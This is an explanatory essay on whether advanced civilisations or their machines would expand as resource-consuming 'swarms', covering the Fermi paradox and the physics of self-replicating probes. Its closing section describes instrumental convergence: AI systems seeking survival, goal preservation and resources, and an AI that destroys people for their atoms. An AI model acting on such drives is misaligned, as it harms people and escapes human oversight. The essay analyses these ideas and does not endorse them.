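# The hegemonising swarm hypothesis: would advanced civilisations expand aggressively against unfamiliar minds?

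## The hypothesis and its parts

A hegemonising swarm is a population of living things or machines that spreads through space, turns the matter it reaches into more of itself, and suppresses or absorbs minds unlike its own. The hegemonising swarm hypothesis is that advanced civilisations, or the machine intelligences they build, tend to become such swarms. If it is true, meeting a much older civilisation would usually be disastrous for the younger one.

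No canonical paper states the hypothesis. Its name comes from science fiction, and its parts come from separate bodies of work: astronomers' arguments about why no aliens are here, philosophers' arguments about what any rational agent would want, and research in game theory and evolutionary biology on how strangers and competitors behave. Most of these writers argued for one part and were not concerned with the others, so anyone assessing the whole hypothesis has to combine the parts first.

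### Where the name comes from

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks published ten books between 1987 and 2012 about the Culture, a rich and loosely anarchic society of humanoids and artificial minds spread through the galaxy. One subplot of *Surface Detail* (2010) follows a campaign to clean up an outbreak of "smatter", the novel's slang for a hegemonising swarm, or "hegswarm". *Russell Letson reviews Iain M. Banks* (Letson, 2010) quotes a passage in which such a swarm begins when self-replicating entities run out of control and try to "turn the totality of the galaxy's matter into nothing but copies of themselves". The narrator also reports a suggestion that even the most polite and empathetic civilisation is "just a hegswarm with a sense of proportion". That joke is the closest the novel comes to the hypothesis, since it implies that swarms and ordinary civilisations differ only in degree.

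The joke does not match events in Banks's galaxy, where a Culture organisation called Restoria, nicknamed Pest Control, puts down swarm outbreaks. The narrator credits it with keeping room for new intelligent life to evolve. Banks made a similar argument in his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*. He allowed that a self-copying machine could fill the universe with itself unless something stopped it, but he thought that AIs would find the project boring, and that the occasional case would probably arise by accident and would not last long against more rounded neighbours.

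The online encyclopaedia of Orion's Arm, a collaborative science fiction project set in the far future, describes several kinds of swarm. *Aggressive Self-replicating Swarm*, also called "Coercive Hegemonising Swarm", describes sentient machines that try to convert as much of the universe as possible into copies of themselves by military or coercive means. *Memetic Self-replicating Swarm* describes swarms that pursue the same goal through persuasion and evangelism. Both entries also mention the "monopathic" swarm, a homogeneous population that expands without regard for the wishes or rights of others and may or may not be intelligent. These categories overlap because coercion and persuasion are methods, while homogeneity describes a swarm's makeup, so a homogeneous swarm could spread by persuasion.

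Neither entry credits Banks, and the one on persuasive swarms dates from July 2002, eight years before *Surface Detail*, so the phrase may not have originated in that novel. More importantly, Banks's definition fits a mindless replicator that has escaped its makers, while the coercive swarm of Orion's Arm is sentient and acts deliberately. A hypothesis about what advanced civilisations tend to become must concern the sentient kind, or at least a replicator that a civilisation chose to release.

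### Self-replicating probes and the missing aliens

Much of the serious argument about expansion starts from the Fermi paradox. The universe is old and large enough to hold billions of potentially habitable planets, yet nobody has found any sign of an alien civilisation. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch where everybody was.

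Self-replicating probes make the tension greater. These spacecraft, also called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, would each fly to a nearby star, mine asteroids or moons to build copies of themselves, and send the copies to further stars to do the same. Robert Freitas published the first quantitative engineering design in 1980. His craft would deliver a "seed" factory of about 443 tons, which would spend 500 years enlarging its manufacturing capacity and then build probes that each carried another seed factory.

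Self-replicating probes can multiply exponentially. If every probe that arrives leads to two further arrivals, the thirty-seventh generation numbers about 137 billion, which is comparable to the lower estimates of the number of stars in the Milky Way. This growth can continue even if most probes fail. If each probe launches *n* copies and a fraction *s* of them survive to reproduce, the population grows whenever *n* × *s* is greater than one. For example, if each probe launches two thousand copies and one in a thousand survives, the population doubles every generation. Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not* uses this point to argue that small, cheap and fallible probes would be good enough even for journeys between galaxies.

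In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart started from a narrower version of the paradox, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he called Fact A. This is stronger evidence than radio silence, because a civilisation might stop broadcasting or never start, but settlers would still be here. Hart also noticed that any explanation based on the aliens' choices, such as a lack of interest in travel, has to hold for every civilisation throughout its history, since one exception could fill the galaxy. In 1981 Frank Tipler extended the reasoning to machines and concluded from the absence of probes that extraterrestrial intelligence does not exist.

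Tipler's inference has a gap, because a small, silent probe could sit unnoticed in the solar system. The physicist Paul Davies has suggested the Moon as a place to look. But a swarm that dismantled asteroids and planets to make more of itself would have visibly altered the solar system or left no one to observe it. Fact A is therefore stronger evidence against hegemonising swarms than against explorers that alter little.

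The expander could be an AI rather than the species that evolved. Live Science reports a preprint in which Sergey Ivliev suggests that aliens may have handed exploration over to superintelligent AI. The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* suggests instead that AI may be a "great filter", an obstacle so hard to pass that few civilisations survive long enough to travel between stars. If the AI outlives its makers, this explanation also needs a reason why the AI doesn't travel between stars.

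### Five separate claims

The hypothesis is a conjunction, and an argument for one part often passes for an argument for all of it. It breaks into five claims:

1. A swarm is physically possible.
2. Advanced agents would want to expand.
3. They would convert most of the matter they reach, leaving little for anyone else.
4. They would act against minds that differ from their own.
5. This is the usual outcome for an advanced civilisation, and not a rare exception.

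The most developed part of the hypothesis is the claim that expansion is physically possible. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that a civilisation could send replicating probes to other galaxies in large numbers, using little time and energy by astronomical standards. They also call the project rational, which bears on the claim that civilisations would want to expand. How the probes would treat anyone they found is a separate question.

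Wanting to expand does not imply conversion either. In 1981 the physicist Gerard O'Neill imagined an alien people whose "Replicators" explore the whole galaxy. Each Replicator checks whether neighbouring stars already have one, and builds a new one only for those that do not. This puts a machine at every star while using almost no matter. Such a population is an expander, meaning that it keeps settling new systems, but it is harmless. Conversion requires the further premise that the expander has some use for nearly unlimited matter and energy. Philosophers try to justify that premise with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, including resources.

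Visible expansion does not settle how a civilisation treats others either. Moore (2022) reviews *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, by Robin Hanson and three colleagues, and considers it a significant advance on the Fermi paradox. The paper's "loud" aliens expand and change the regions they hold in ways that others could see. A loud civilisation might exterminate its neighbours, fence off their planets as reserves, or never meet any.

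The hypothesis holds only if all of its claims do, so confidence in the whole falls quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to physical possibility and 0.7 each to expansion, conversion and action against others, assuming each time that the earlier claims hold. The product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.31, before considering how common the outcome would be. A reader can therefore find every step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

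One connection between these claims is much stronger than the others, however. If an expander converts most of the matter in an inhabited region, the inhabitants suffer whether or not it has any view about them. Conversion is therefore nearly enough to establish the fourth claim, even without hostility. But it does not establish a *motive* against unfamiliar minds, and much of the confusion about swarms comes from conflating several motives.

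### Four ways to act against other minds

Indifferent harm is destruction as a side effect. A probe sent to make planets habitable for its builders might strip a world's surface and replace its atmosphere without detecting that something lived there. This would look like an attack to the inhabitants, but the probe would have done the same to a lifeless planet, and it would have left them alone if they had lived somewhere it had no use for.

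Strategic suppression means attacking or confining other minds because they might become rivals or threats, so a credible guarantee of harmlessness would remove the motive. Carl Sagan and William Newman gave a mild example in their 1983 reply to Tipler. They thought he had underestimated how fast his probes would multiply, and that the probes, if left alone, should already have begun to consume most of the galaxy's mass. They argued that intelligent species would foresee this, decline to build such probes and try to destroy any they detected. The probes may have no minds at all, but the same reasoning could lead an older civilisation to confine a young one to its home planet before it can build weapons.

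Intolerance proper means attacking or remaking other minds because they are different, even when they pose no threat and hold nothing the attacker wants. The Idirans, the warrior empire in Banks's first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, come close to this. Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, describes them as wanting to turn the universe into a fundamentalist and militaristic regime and to obliterate all other life and culture. Neither promising good behaviour nor moving out of the way would satisfy such an enemy. Intolerance is the rarest motive in the arguments for the hypothesis, most of which are based on resources or fear.

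Absorption ends the difference between minds by persuasion, merger or rewriting instead of killing. Banks's remedy for a runaway replicator was to alter its software a little "and make friends", which avoids violence but still leaves the universe with one fewer kind of agent. Several critics have said that the Culture absorbs everyone in this way. Norman describes Patricia Kerslake's argument that the Culture is so attractive that other societies give up their identities to join it, and Sherryl Vint's view that it offers comfort through sameness. Heath's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) opens with a friend's comparison to the street dogs of Thailand. The friend's point is that when dogs of any breed are released, their descendants revert to the same universal dog within a couple of generations. Heath then treats culture in Banks's universe as a replicator in its own right.

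Banks rejected the charge, saying that the Culture was not deliberately trying to turn others into versions of itself, though this would probably happen anyway among the most advanced civilisations. Norman agrees with him, and points out that after the Culture won its war with the Idirans, only a few of the survivors joined it, while many went into exile or set up independent habitats. The Idirans' computer network, however, became a Culture Mind in all but name.

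The dispute exposes a weakness in the definition of a swarm. If freely chosen imitation counts as absorption, almost any successful way of life is a hegemonising swarm, and the hypothesis becomes easy to confirm and not very alarming. Orion's Arm uses this broad definition, listing missionaries in Africa and McDonald's in China among its human examples of persuasive swarms. A stricter definition would count persuasion only where the other party could not realistically have stayed as it was. Under either definition, evidence that cultures converge is poor evidence that civilisations kill.

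### Three neighbouring ideas

Grey goo is a mindless replicator, usually imagined as microscopic machines that consume a planet's surface. Orion's Arm treats it as the nonsentient equivalent of an aggressive swarm.

Berserkers, from Fred Saberhagen's novels, are machines built to seek out and exterminate life, whereas a hegemonising swarm may kill merely to obtain material.

In the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, civilisations hide and strike first because they fear one another. This could happen even if none of them expanded or converted anything.

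### How much the hypothesis claims

The claim about the usual outcome, that "civilisations become swarms", can mean that most of them do, that at least one does, or that the ones that end up controlling most of the future do. What would count as evidence depends on which meaning is intended.

The version about most civilisations is the hardest to support, because humans know of only one technological civilisation, and it has not settled another planet.

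The version that requires only at least one civilisation to become a swarm is a much weaker claim. Let *p* be the chance that any given civilisation becomes a swarm and *N* the number of civilisations. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one swarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a thousand, a thousand civilisations give a 63 per cent chance, and ten thousand make it nearly certain. This is Hart's point about exceptions in another form. But the calculation depends heavily on independence. If every sufficiently clever mind finds self-copying pointless, as Banks supposed, or if some physical obstacle stops every attempt, the civilisations all fail to become swarms for the same reason, and a larger *N* does not raise the chance.

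The remaining version of the hypothesis weights civilisations by the resources they come to control. Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred expands, and that each expander ends up with ten thousand times the resources of one that stays at home. Expanders then hold about 99 per cent of all resources, even though most civilisations are peaceful and stay at home. This calculation supports expansion but does not show that expanders would be hostile. If one expander in ten is hostile and the hostile ones grow no faster than the rest, they hold about a tenth of expanders' resources. For hegemonising swarms to hold most resources in the future, hostility has to give them an advantage, either by winning territory that peaceful expanders lose or by stopping peaceful expanders from forming.

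Fact A is stronger evidence against some of these versions than others. A swarm that arose in the Milky Way long ago should have reached us by now, so if most civilisations become swarms, civilisations must be very rare or very recent. But a single swarm still on its way from a distant galaxy would be consistent with everything observed so far. Discovering one old, peaceful neighbour would be evidence against the view that most civilisations become swarms, but much weaker evidence against the view that at least one has.

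## How fast a swarm could spread

According to calculations published since 1975, a civilisation could settle the whole Milky Way in anywhere from less than a million years to about a billion years. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so even the slow estimates leave plenty of time for a swarm to have arrived. Later work extends the argument from one galaxy to most of the universe.

### Crossing the galaxy

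Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, supposed that humans sent expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Each colony would later send out its own expeditions. If nobody paused between trips, the frontier would expand in all directions at that speed and cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If settlers paused for about as long as each trip had taken, the time would roughly double.

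Hart rounded this up to 2 million years and used it as a unit of time. The galaxy is about 5,000 units old. If aliens are willing and able to travel but have not had time to get here, then the galaxy went some 5,000 units without a star-travelling species, and humans came along less than one unit after the first. Hart thought this too much of a coincidence. His argument doesn't depend much on the speed he chose. Ships a hundred times slower would make the unit 200 million years, and the galaxy would still be 50 units old.

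Hart also estimated how much fuel a ship would need. A ship of mass *M* moving at 0.1c has kinetic energy of about 0.005*Mc*². Fusing a mass *F* of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007*Fc*², and Hart assumed that an engine could use a third of it. Setting the usable energy equal to the kinetic energy gives *F* = 2.14*M*, so the ship and its fuel together have a mass of 3.14*M*. The ship must also carry the fuel for stopping, so the factor of 3.14 applies twice, and the total is nearly ten times the mass of the ship alone. Hart called this a modest requirement because hydrogen is cheap and abundant.

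In 1980 Tipler replaced the settlers with self-replicating probes, which changed the cost more than the speed. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the original species has to build only a few probes, enough for at least one to copy itself in another solar system, and the rest of the galaxy follows "with no further expense to the original species". Tipler allowed 300 million years for this, much longer than Hart did, because he assumed rockets no better than those of his own time. Crossing a disc 100,000 light years wide in that time takes an average speed of only about 100 kilometres per second, including stops.

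Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, gives a formula that shows how much the stops matter. Let *h* be the length of a hop between stars, *v* the speed of a probe, and *R* the time between a probe's arrival and the launch of its copies. The frontier then advances at

*h* / (*R* + *h*/*v*).

Barlow assumed hops of 100 light years, probes travelling at 0.01c and 1,000 years of construction at each stop. Each hop then includes 10,000 years of flight, so the frontier moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about 10 million years. Faster probes bring a less than proportional gain because construction still takes 1,000 years. At 0.1c the flight also takes 1,000 years, so the frontier moves at half the probes' speed and the crossing takes twice as long as nonstop flight, as in Hart's estimate. Replication matters more than speed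 in Barlow's comparison with an earlier simulation, where probes that travelled ten times faster but could not replicate needed about 100 million years.

Barlow also works out that if civilisations that explore the galaxy arise less than once every 10 million years, and the first of them lasts longer than that, it can have machines throughout the galaxy before a rival appears. It would know of all later civilisations and could control their growth, which he calls "galactic hegemony". This requires no hostility. The probes he proposes would wait for instructions if they found complex life, and would use up at most a handful of minor planets and comets in each system. But a sufficiently early expander would be capable of strategic suppression, even if it never had a motive for it.

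Some models give longer times. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) puts the published range for filling the galaxy at 4 million to 300 million years. A range of 50 million to one billion years comes from Newman and Sagan, who modelled settlement as the slow diffusion of a growing population. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis proposed a model in which some colonies never send out ships, so expansion can stall and leave large empty pockets. Barlow replies that his probes would avoid this because each colony that reproduces would send out more than five probes, and colonies in radio contact would notice a gap and aim more probes at it. Landis's model is more plausible for settlers, who can lose interest, than for machines whose only task is to spread.

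### Reaching other galaxies

Hart's frontier advances by short hops. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg proposed aiming probes directly at every galaxy within range, which would eliminate most of the hops. A longer flight needs little more energy than a short one, because a probe can coast once it reaches cruising speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part that lands and builds, weighs 30 grams. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and yet grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They also give results for a 500-ton replicator, based on Freitas's 1980 design. A fixed launcher at home, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, supplies the initial speed, so the probe carries fuel only for stopping. Stopping still takes a lot of fuel, because the amount needed grows exponentially with speed. A fission rocket that can stop a 30-gram replicator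 from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tons at launch, while one that can stop it from 80% of the speed of light weighs about 32 million tons, so weaker fuels are better suited to slower probes.

The energy comes from the Sun. Machines would dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors, and each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next. The process would take 31 years, starting from one square kilometre of solar panels. The collectors could then power the launches.

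| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | 0.5c | 0.8c | 0.99c |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tons | 15 tons | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Total energy in joules | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Launch time, 500-ton replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

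The launch times hold only if the project gets all the power the collectors can supply. The six hours in the paper's title is the launch time for the fusion case. The bottom row may be more informative, since it shows that even with a replicator about 17 million times heavier, the launch time is negligible by astronomical standards.

A replicator that reached a new galaxy would build its own solar collectors and launch probes at the stars around it. It could claim nearly every star in two or three generations of copying. Barlow's scheme, which uses hops of 100 light years, needs about a thousand generations to cover the Milky Way.

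Armstrong and Sandberg then ran the calculation backwards, counting the galaxies from which a probe could already have reached us. They found 2.6 million if probes launched two billion years ago and travelled at 0.5c, and 388 million if they launched five billion years ago and travelled at 0.99c. In Oxford University's *Silence in the sky*, Sandberg says the result makes Fermi's question tougher "by a factor of billions". That overstates the backward count, which reaches only hundreds of millions. Billions is the number of galaxies that probes leaving now could reach.

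The two authors think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable part of the design. At 0.99c, hitting a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy an unshielded probe. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is exp(*dA*ρ), where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous specks. For the most distant galaxies the exponent is about 3.4, which gives 31 probes, rounded up to 40 in the design. If space held ten times as many dangerous specks, the exponent would be 34 and each of those galaxies would need roughly 700 trillion probes. Shielding or lower speeds would reduce the number, but the claim that one star could seed billions of galaxies in an afternoon depends on a density that nobody has measured precisely.

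### Expanders in an expanding universe

Estimating how full the universe should be by now takes more than counting the galaxies within reach of one starting point, because expanders may start in many places at different times and run into one another while the galaxies move apart. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, noticed that physicists already had the mathematics for this. They use it for phase transitions in the early universe, in which bubbles of a new state appear at random, grow and merge, much as bubbles of steam do in boiling water.

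In its simplest form, the fraction of space still empty at time *t* is

*g*(*t*) = exp[−∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′],

where *f*(*t*′) is the rate at which expanders appear per unit of volume at an earlier time *t*′, and *V*(*t*′, *t*) is the volume that one of them has covered since. The integral adds up the expanders expected to have reached any given place. Olson ties the rate of appearance to the number of Earth-like planets old enough for intelligence to have evolved, which makes expanders very rare before the universe was about 7.5 billion years old. He also adds a delay between the passing of the first probes and any visible change to the matter they have reached.

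In Olson's main example, probes travel at 0.5c and the delay is 100 million years. About one expander appears every billion years in each 100 cubic gigalight-years, a cube about 4.6 billion light years on a side. (Olson mistakenly gives this as 100 billion cubic light years, which is far too small.) With these numbers, about 88 per cent of the universe is already full. He chose them to give convenient timescales and does not present them as the most likely.

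The trade-off between speed and rarity is more useful than the 88 per cent figure. The filled fraction depends on the rate at which expanders appear multiplied by the cube of their speed, so expanders that are ten times faster can be a thousand times rarer and fill just as much space. Expanders at 0.01c would have to be 125,000 times as common as those at 0.5c to fill the same fraction. Starting early also greatly increases the volume an expander ends up with. In the main example, one that starts today ends up with about 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and a very early one gets several hundred times more than that.

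Very fast expanders would also give little warning, because they follow close behind their own light. In one of Olson's scenarios, the probes travel at 94 per cent of the speed of light and wait 800 million years before changing anything visibly. In that scenario, 98.8 per cent of the universe would be full by now, but only 2.5 per cent of the places not yet filled could see any of it.

Olson's model assumes that expanding civilisations try to control as much matter as they can and then burn it for energy. A follow-up, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), notes that the model also treats the universe as smooth, which is inaccurate on small scales, and uses a rough average for the rate at which these civilisations appear. The conclusions held up when that rate was changed substantially.

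### Kipping's three-parameter model

In June 2026 the Columbia University astronomer David Kipping published a simpler version with only three parameters in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026). The spawn rate, λ, is how many new expanders arise per galaxy per billion years. The speed, *u*, is how fast each one spreads past the galaxies around it. The start time, *t*ₛ, is the earliest any can arise. Kipping calls the expanders "infections", meaning any self-spreading change that leaves a region without observers like us. That includes a hegemonising swarm but not a harmless explorer.

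A galaxy can fall in two ways. It can produce a swarm itself, or a swarm from elsewhere can reach it. If *X* is the expected number of such events for a typical galaxy by time *t*, the chance that none has happened is exp(−*X*). The filled fraction is therefore

*f* = 1 − exp(−*X*),

with

*X* = λ(*t* − *t*ₛ) + (4π*n*λ*u*³/3) ∫ [∫ d*t*″/*a*(*t*″)]³ d*t*′.

The first term of *X* covers swarms that arise in the galaxy itself, and the second covers those that arrive from outside. *n* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, which Kipping sets at 0.01 per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years), and *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. The inner integral runs from a swarm's birth at *t*′ to the present. Multiplying it by *u* gives the distance the swarm has covered, measured at the universe's present scale. Cubing that distance gives a volume, and the outer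 integral, from *t*ₛ to the present, sums over all possible times of birth.

Kipping uses two start times, 4.5 billion and 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. The earlier one assumes that rocky planets formed almost at once and that intelligence then took about as long to evolve as it did on Earth. The later one allows the same 4.5 billion years after the oldest well-dated small planets formed, around the star Kepler-444, when the universe was 2.8 billion years old.

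With the earlier start and a speed of 0.1c, swarms fill half the universe by today if λ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that about one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 10¹⁷, has ever produced one. With the later start and the same speed, the threshold is one galaxy in 240,000, or about one star in 2.4 × 10¹⁶. If swarms travel near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion, or about one star in 10²⁰, is enough with the earlier start.

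A tenfold increase in the spawn rate λ takes the universe from half full, at *X* = 0.69, to 99.9 per cent full, at *X* = 6.9. Nobody knows λ to within many powers of ten, so it would be a coincidence if the true value fell within that narrow range. We could still be living in one of the last empty regions. Kipping discusses how much our own existence can count as evidence, which depends on disputed rules of anthropic reasoning.

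λ combines two unknowns: how often technological civilisations arise, and how often they turn into swarms. Suppose every galaxy has produced a thousand civilisations, and swarms expand at 0.1c. For the universe to be less than half full, fewer than about one civilisation in a billion can have become a swarm, so most civilisations can't have done so. But if only one galaxy in ten million has ever produced a civilisation, every one of them could have become a swarm without filling half the universe. An empty sky therefore implies that civilisations and swarming can't both be common, but we can't tell from it which of the two is rare.

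Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) places Kipping's paper in the tradition of Hart and Tipler and stresses that its model is deliberately simple. Kipping argues that each extra assumption gives critics something to attack. He cites Hanson's model of loud aliens, which relies on a particular theory of how life evolves and became less convincing when other researchers challenged that theory. This is a good reason to start with a simple model, but it doesn't make the remaining assumptions more likely to be true.

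### Checking the result by hand

One can check the size of Kipping's answer without a computer by pretending that the universe does not expand. In a static universe the integrals reduce to

*X* = λ*T* + (π*n*λ*u*³/3)*T*⁴,

where *T* is the time since swarms became possible. One factor of *T* comes from the chances for a swarm to arise and three come from the volume it covers.

For the earlier start, *T* is 9.3 billion years. Light travels about 307 megaparsecs in a billion years, so 0.1c is 30.7 megaparsecs per billion years, and *u*³ is about 28,800. With *n* at 0.01, the factor π*nu*³/3 comes to about 302. *T*⁴ is about 7,480, and the product of the two is about 2.26 million. So

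*X* ≈ λ × (9.3 + 2,260,000).

The 9.3 accounts for swarms that a galaxy produces itself. It is negligible, so almost every galaxy that is taken over is taken over by a swarm from elsewhere. Setting *X* to 0.693 for a half-full universe gives λ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ per galaxy per billion years, which means about one galaxy in 350,000 produces a swarm over the whole period.

In the full model, the figure is only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, a little over a third as much, because the universe is expanding. When the universe was 4.5 billion years old, the distances between galaxies were only about 41 per cent of what they are now, so a swarm moving at 0.1c past its neighbours reached new galaxies faster than it would today. A swarm that set out then has covered about 1.4 billion light years, measured at today's scale, against 0.93 billion in the static universe, so it fills about 3.3 times the volume. Swarms that set out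 later gained less, and the average is about 2.8 times the volume. Since each swarm fills more of the universe, it takes fewer swarms to fill half.

In the future the effect reverses. As galaxies move further apart, a swarm covers less distance each year, measured by where the galaxies are today, and there is a limit to how far it can ever get. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes, if they left now at 0.5c, could never reach galaxies that are now more than about 4 billion light years away.

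The static formula also explains why the thresholds are so low. The time needed to fill half the universe varies as λ to the power of −1/4, so if swarms are ten thousand times rarer, filling half the universe takes only ten times longer.

### What the calculations take for granted

All the probe calculations assume a working replicator. Barlow discusses what one might look like, as do Armstrong and Sandberg, but Olson and Kipping include only its effects in their equations.

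They also assume that machines can survive very long flights. At Kipping's density, galaxies are on average about 15 million light years apart, so a flight between neighbours takes some 150 million years at 0.1c. Real galaxies cluster, which shortens many of the trips, but human spacecraft have been shown to last only about half a century. Sending more probes protects against accidents such as collisions, which destroy only some of them. It doesn't help if every probe fails for the same reason, for example because a material they all contain decays in 50 million years. No swarm would then spread beyond its home galaxy, leaving only Hart's argument about expansion within our own.

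Some of the simplifications matter much less. Kipping allows no time for building copies and assumes that a swarm fills a galaxy instantly. By Barlow's formula, even a pause of 10 million years slows the frontier by only about 6 per cent when the flight takes 150 million years. Kipping and Olson also assume that swarms spread at a constant speed relative to the galaxies around them, although a coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to those galaxies as the universe expands. Swarms that stop, copy themselves and launch again would regain the lost speed at each launch.

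In Kipping's model, a filled galaxy stays filled. If a swarm died out, or stopped spreading after a few million galaxies, it would leave room for new observers, and the thresholds would rise. Copying errors or predators among the probes might cause either outcome, although Wiley thinks neither problem is likely to stop an expansion.

The assumption that matters most for the hegemonising swarm hypothesis is that a filled region holds no observers like us. O'Neill's harmless Replicators could spread just as fast and leave every inhabited planet alone. The unobtrusive "police probes" that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could do the same, occupying the universe only to stop anyone else from doing so. In either case we could still exist in a full universe, so the thresholds, like Fact A, are evidence mainly against destructive expanders.

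### How close the engineering is

Barlow wrote in 2012 that his scheme needed a propulsion system capable of about 0.01c and an AI system able to replicate itself from the resources of an ordinary star system. Neither existed, but he expected both within a few hundred years. Each probe would carry a set of robots and a slow assembler, weighing about 10 million tons with fuel, and these would build a large factory in the new star system to make the next probes. The AI would need to be very good at narrow tasks, such as judging what an asteroid is made of and whether a robot could move it, but it would not need human initiative. Barlow said such AI was far beyond what was possible at the time, a remark that is now badly out of date. Manufacturing is a separate problem, because the machines would have to make the factory and the next probes from raw rock and ice.

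Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, is much more optimistic. Ellery works at the Centre for Self-Replication Research at Carleton University in Canada and has argued for years that these machines are feasible. He calls self-replication a near-term capability and thinks it may come before interstellar propulsion, which he expects to be practical within half a century. He also proposes that a visiting probe could manufacture on the Moon, using lunar material to build nuclear reactors based on the simple British Magnox design. He doubts that large language models would suit a probe, since they do not learn by sensing and acting in the physical world, and prefers systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Ellery is an advocate as well as an engineer, and his dates are forecasts, but he lists specific machines and materials that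 other engineers can check.

Intergalactic flight is further off. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a blog post, assumes probes travelling at about 0.9c and lists what they would have to do: withstand hard acceleration at launch, survive for up to billions of years in deep space, find the target galaxy, slow almost to a standstill and land somewhere useful. At 0.9c, even tiny collisions release a great deal of energy, and radiation from ahead becomes more energetic and more damaging.

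Kipping suggests that 0.1c is plausibly within human reach in a few decades, citing Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push very light sails to nearby stars with a powerful laser. That would meet the speed requirement, but Starshot's sails were designed to take measurements as they flew past their targets. They had no means of stopping, so they could not have mined an asteroid or copied themselves.

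## Reasons to expand and reasons to stop

A civilisation that could fill the galaxy in ten million years might not want to. The best-known argument that it would want to comes from writers on AI safety, who had machines on Earth in mind. The argument also applies to any other agent that pursues a goal, including a civilisation that acts as a unit.

### Why most goals call for resources

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that highly capable AI systems of almost any design would share certain "basic drives", such as surviving, keeping their current goals and gathering resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis. For a civilisation able to cross space, the argument runs as follows:

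1. The agent has a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. Its intelligence puts no limit on what the goal can be. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Matter and energy help with nearly every goal, because the agent can turn them into computers, probes, defences or the thing it wants.
4. Nearly every capable agent will therefore try to acquire more of them.
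5. Other star systems contain matter and energy, and so do the worlds and bodies of whoever lives there.

Bostrom's standard example is an AI that is instructed to make paperclips and turns as much matter as it can into them. It destroys people without hostility, because they are, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it, "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The argument therefore predicts indifferent harm. It also lends some support to strategic suppression, because Bostrom adds that humans might threaten the agent's plans, but it gives no reason to expect intolerance proper.

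### What the formal version proves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned this into a mathematical model. Its universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step an agent takes one action in each region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region separately, adds up the scores, and follows the feasible plan with the highest total.

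An agent is *indifferent* to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that may need resources to start but returns them all and produces more, as solar panels do when they generate more energy than it took to make them. A *free lunch* needs no resources to start.

If a region the agent is indifferent to offers a free lunch, at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from that region. This result is weak, because a plan that leaves the region alone might be equally good. It becomes stronger if the extra resources are useful. Let *u* be the best score the agent can achieve in all other regions without resources from this one, and *W* the score it can achieve there with them. If *W* is greater than *u*, every best plan takes something from the region. This is because the agent's score for the region itself is constant, so any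 plan that leaves it alone scores lower overall than one that uses its resources.

The last theorem covers agents that do care about the region. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's fate could make to the agent's score. Every best plan still takes something if

*W* > *u* + Δ.

In other words, mild concern for the inhabitants protects them only while the gains elsewhere are small.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. The model is useful mainly for testing objections, such as Frank Tipler's 2015 claim that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. But an agent that has found plenty elsewhere can take the inhabited region's resources as well, and will leave them only if taking them uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen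 and Soares think this implausible for Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 10⁸ joules in living matter.

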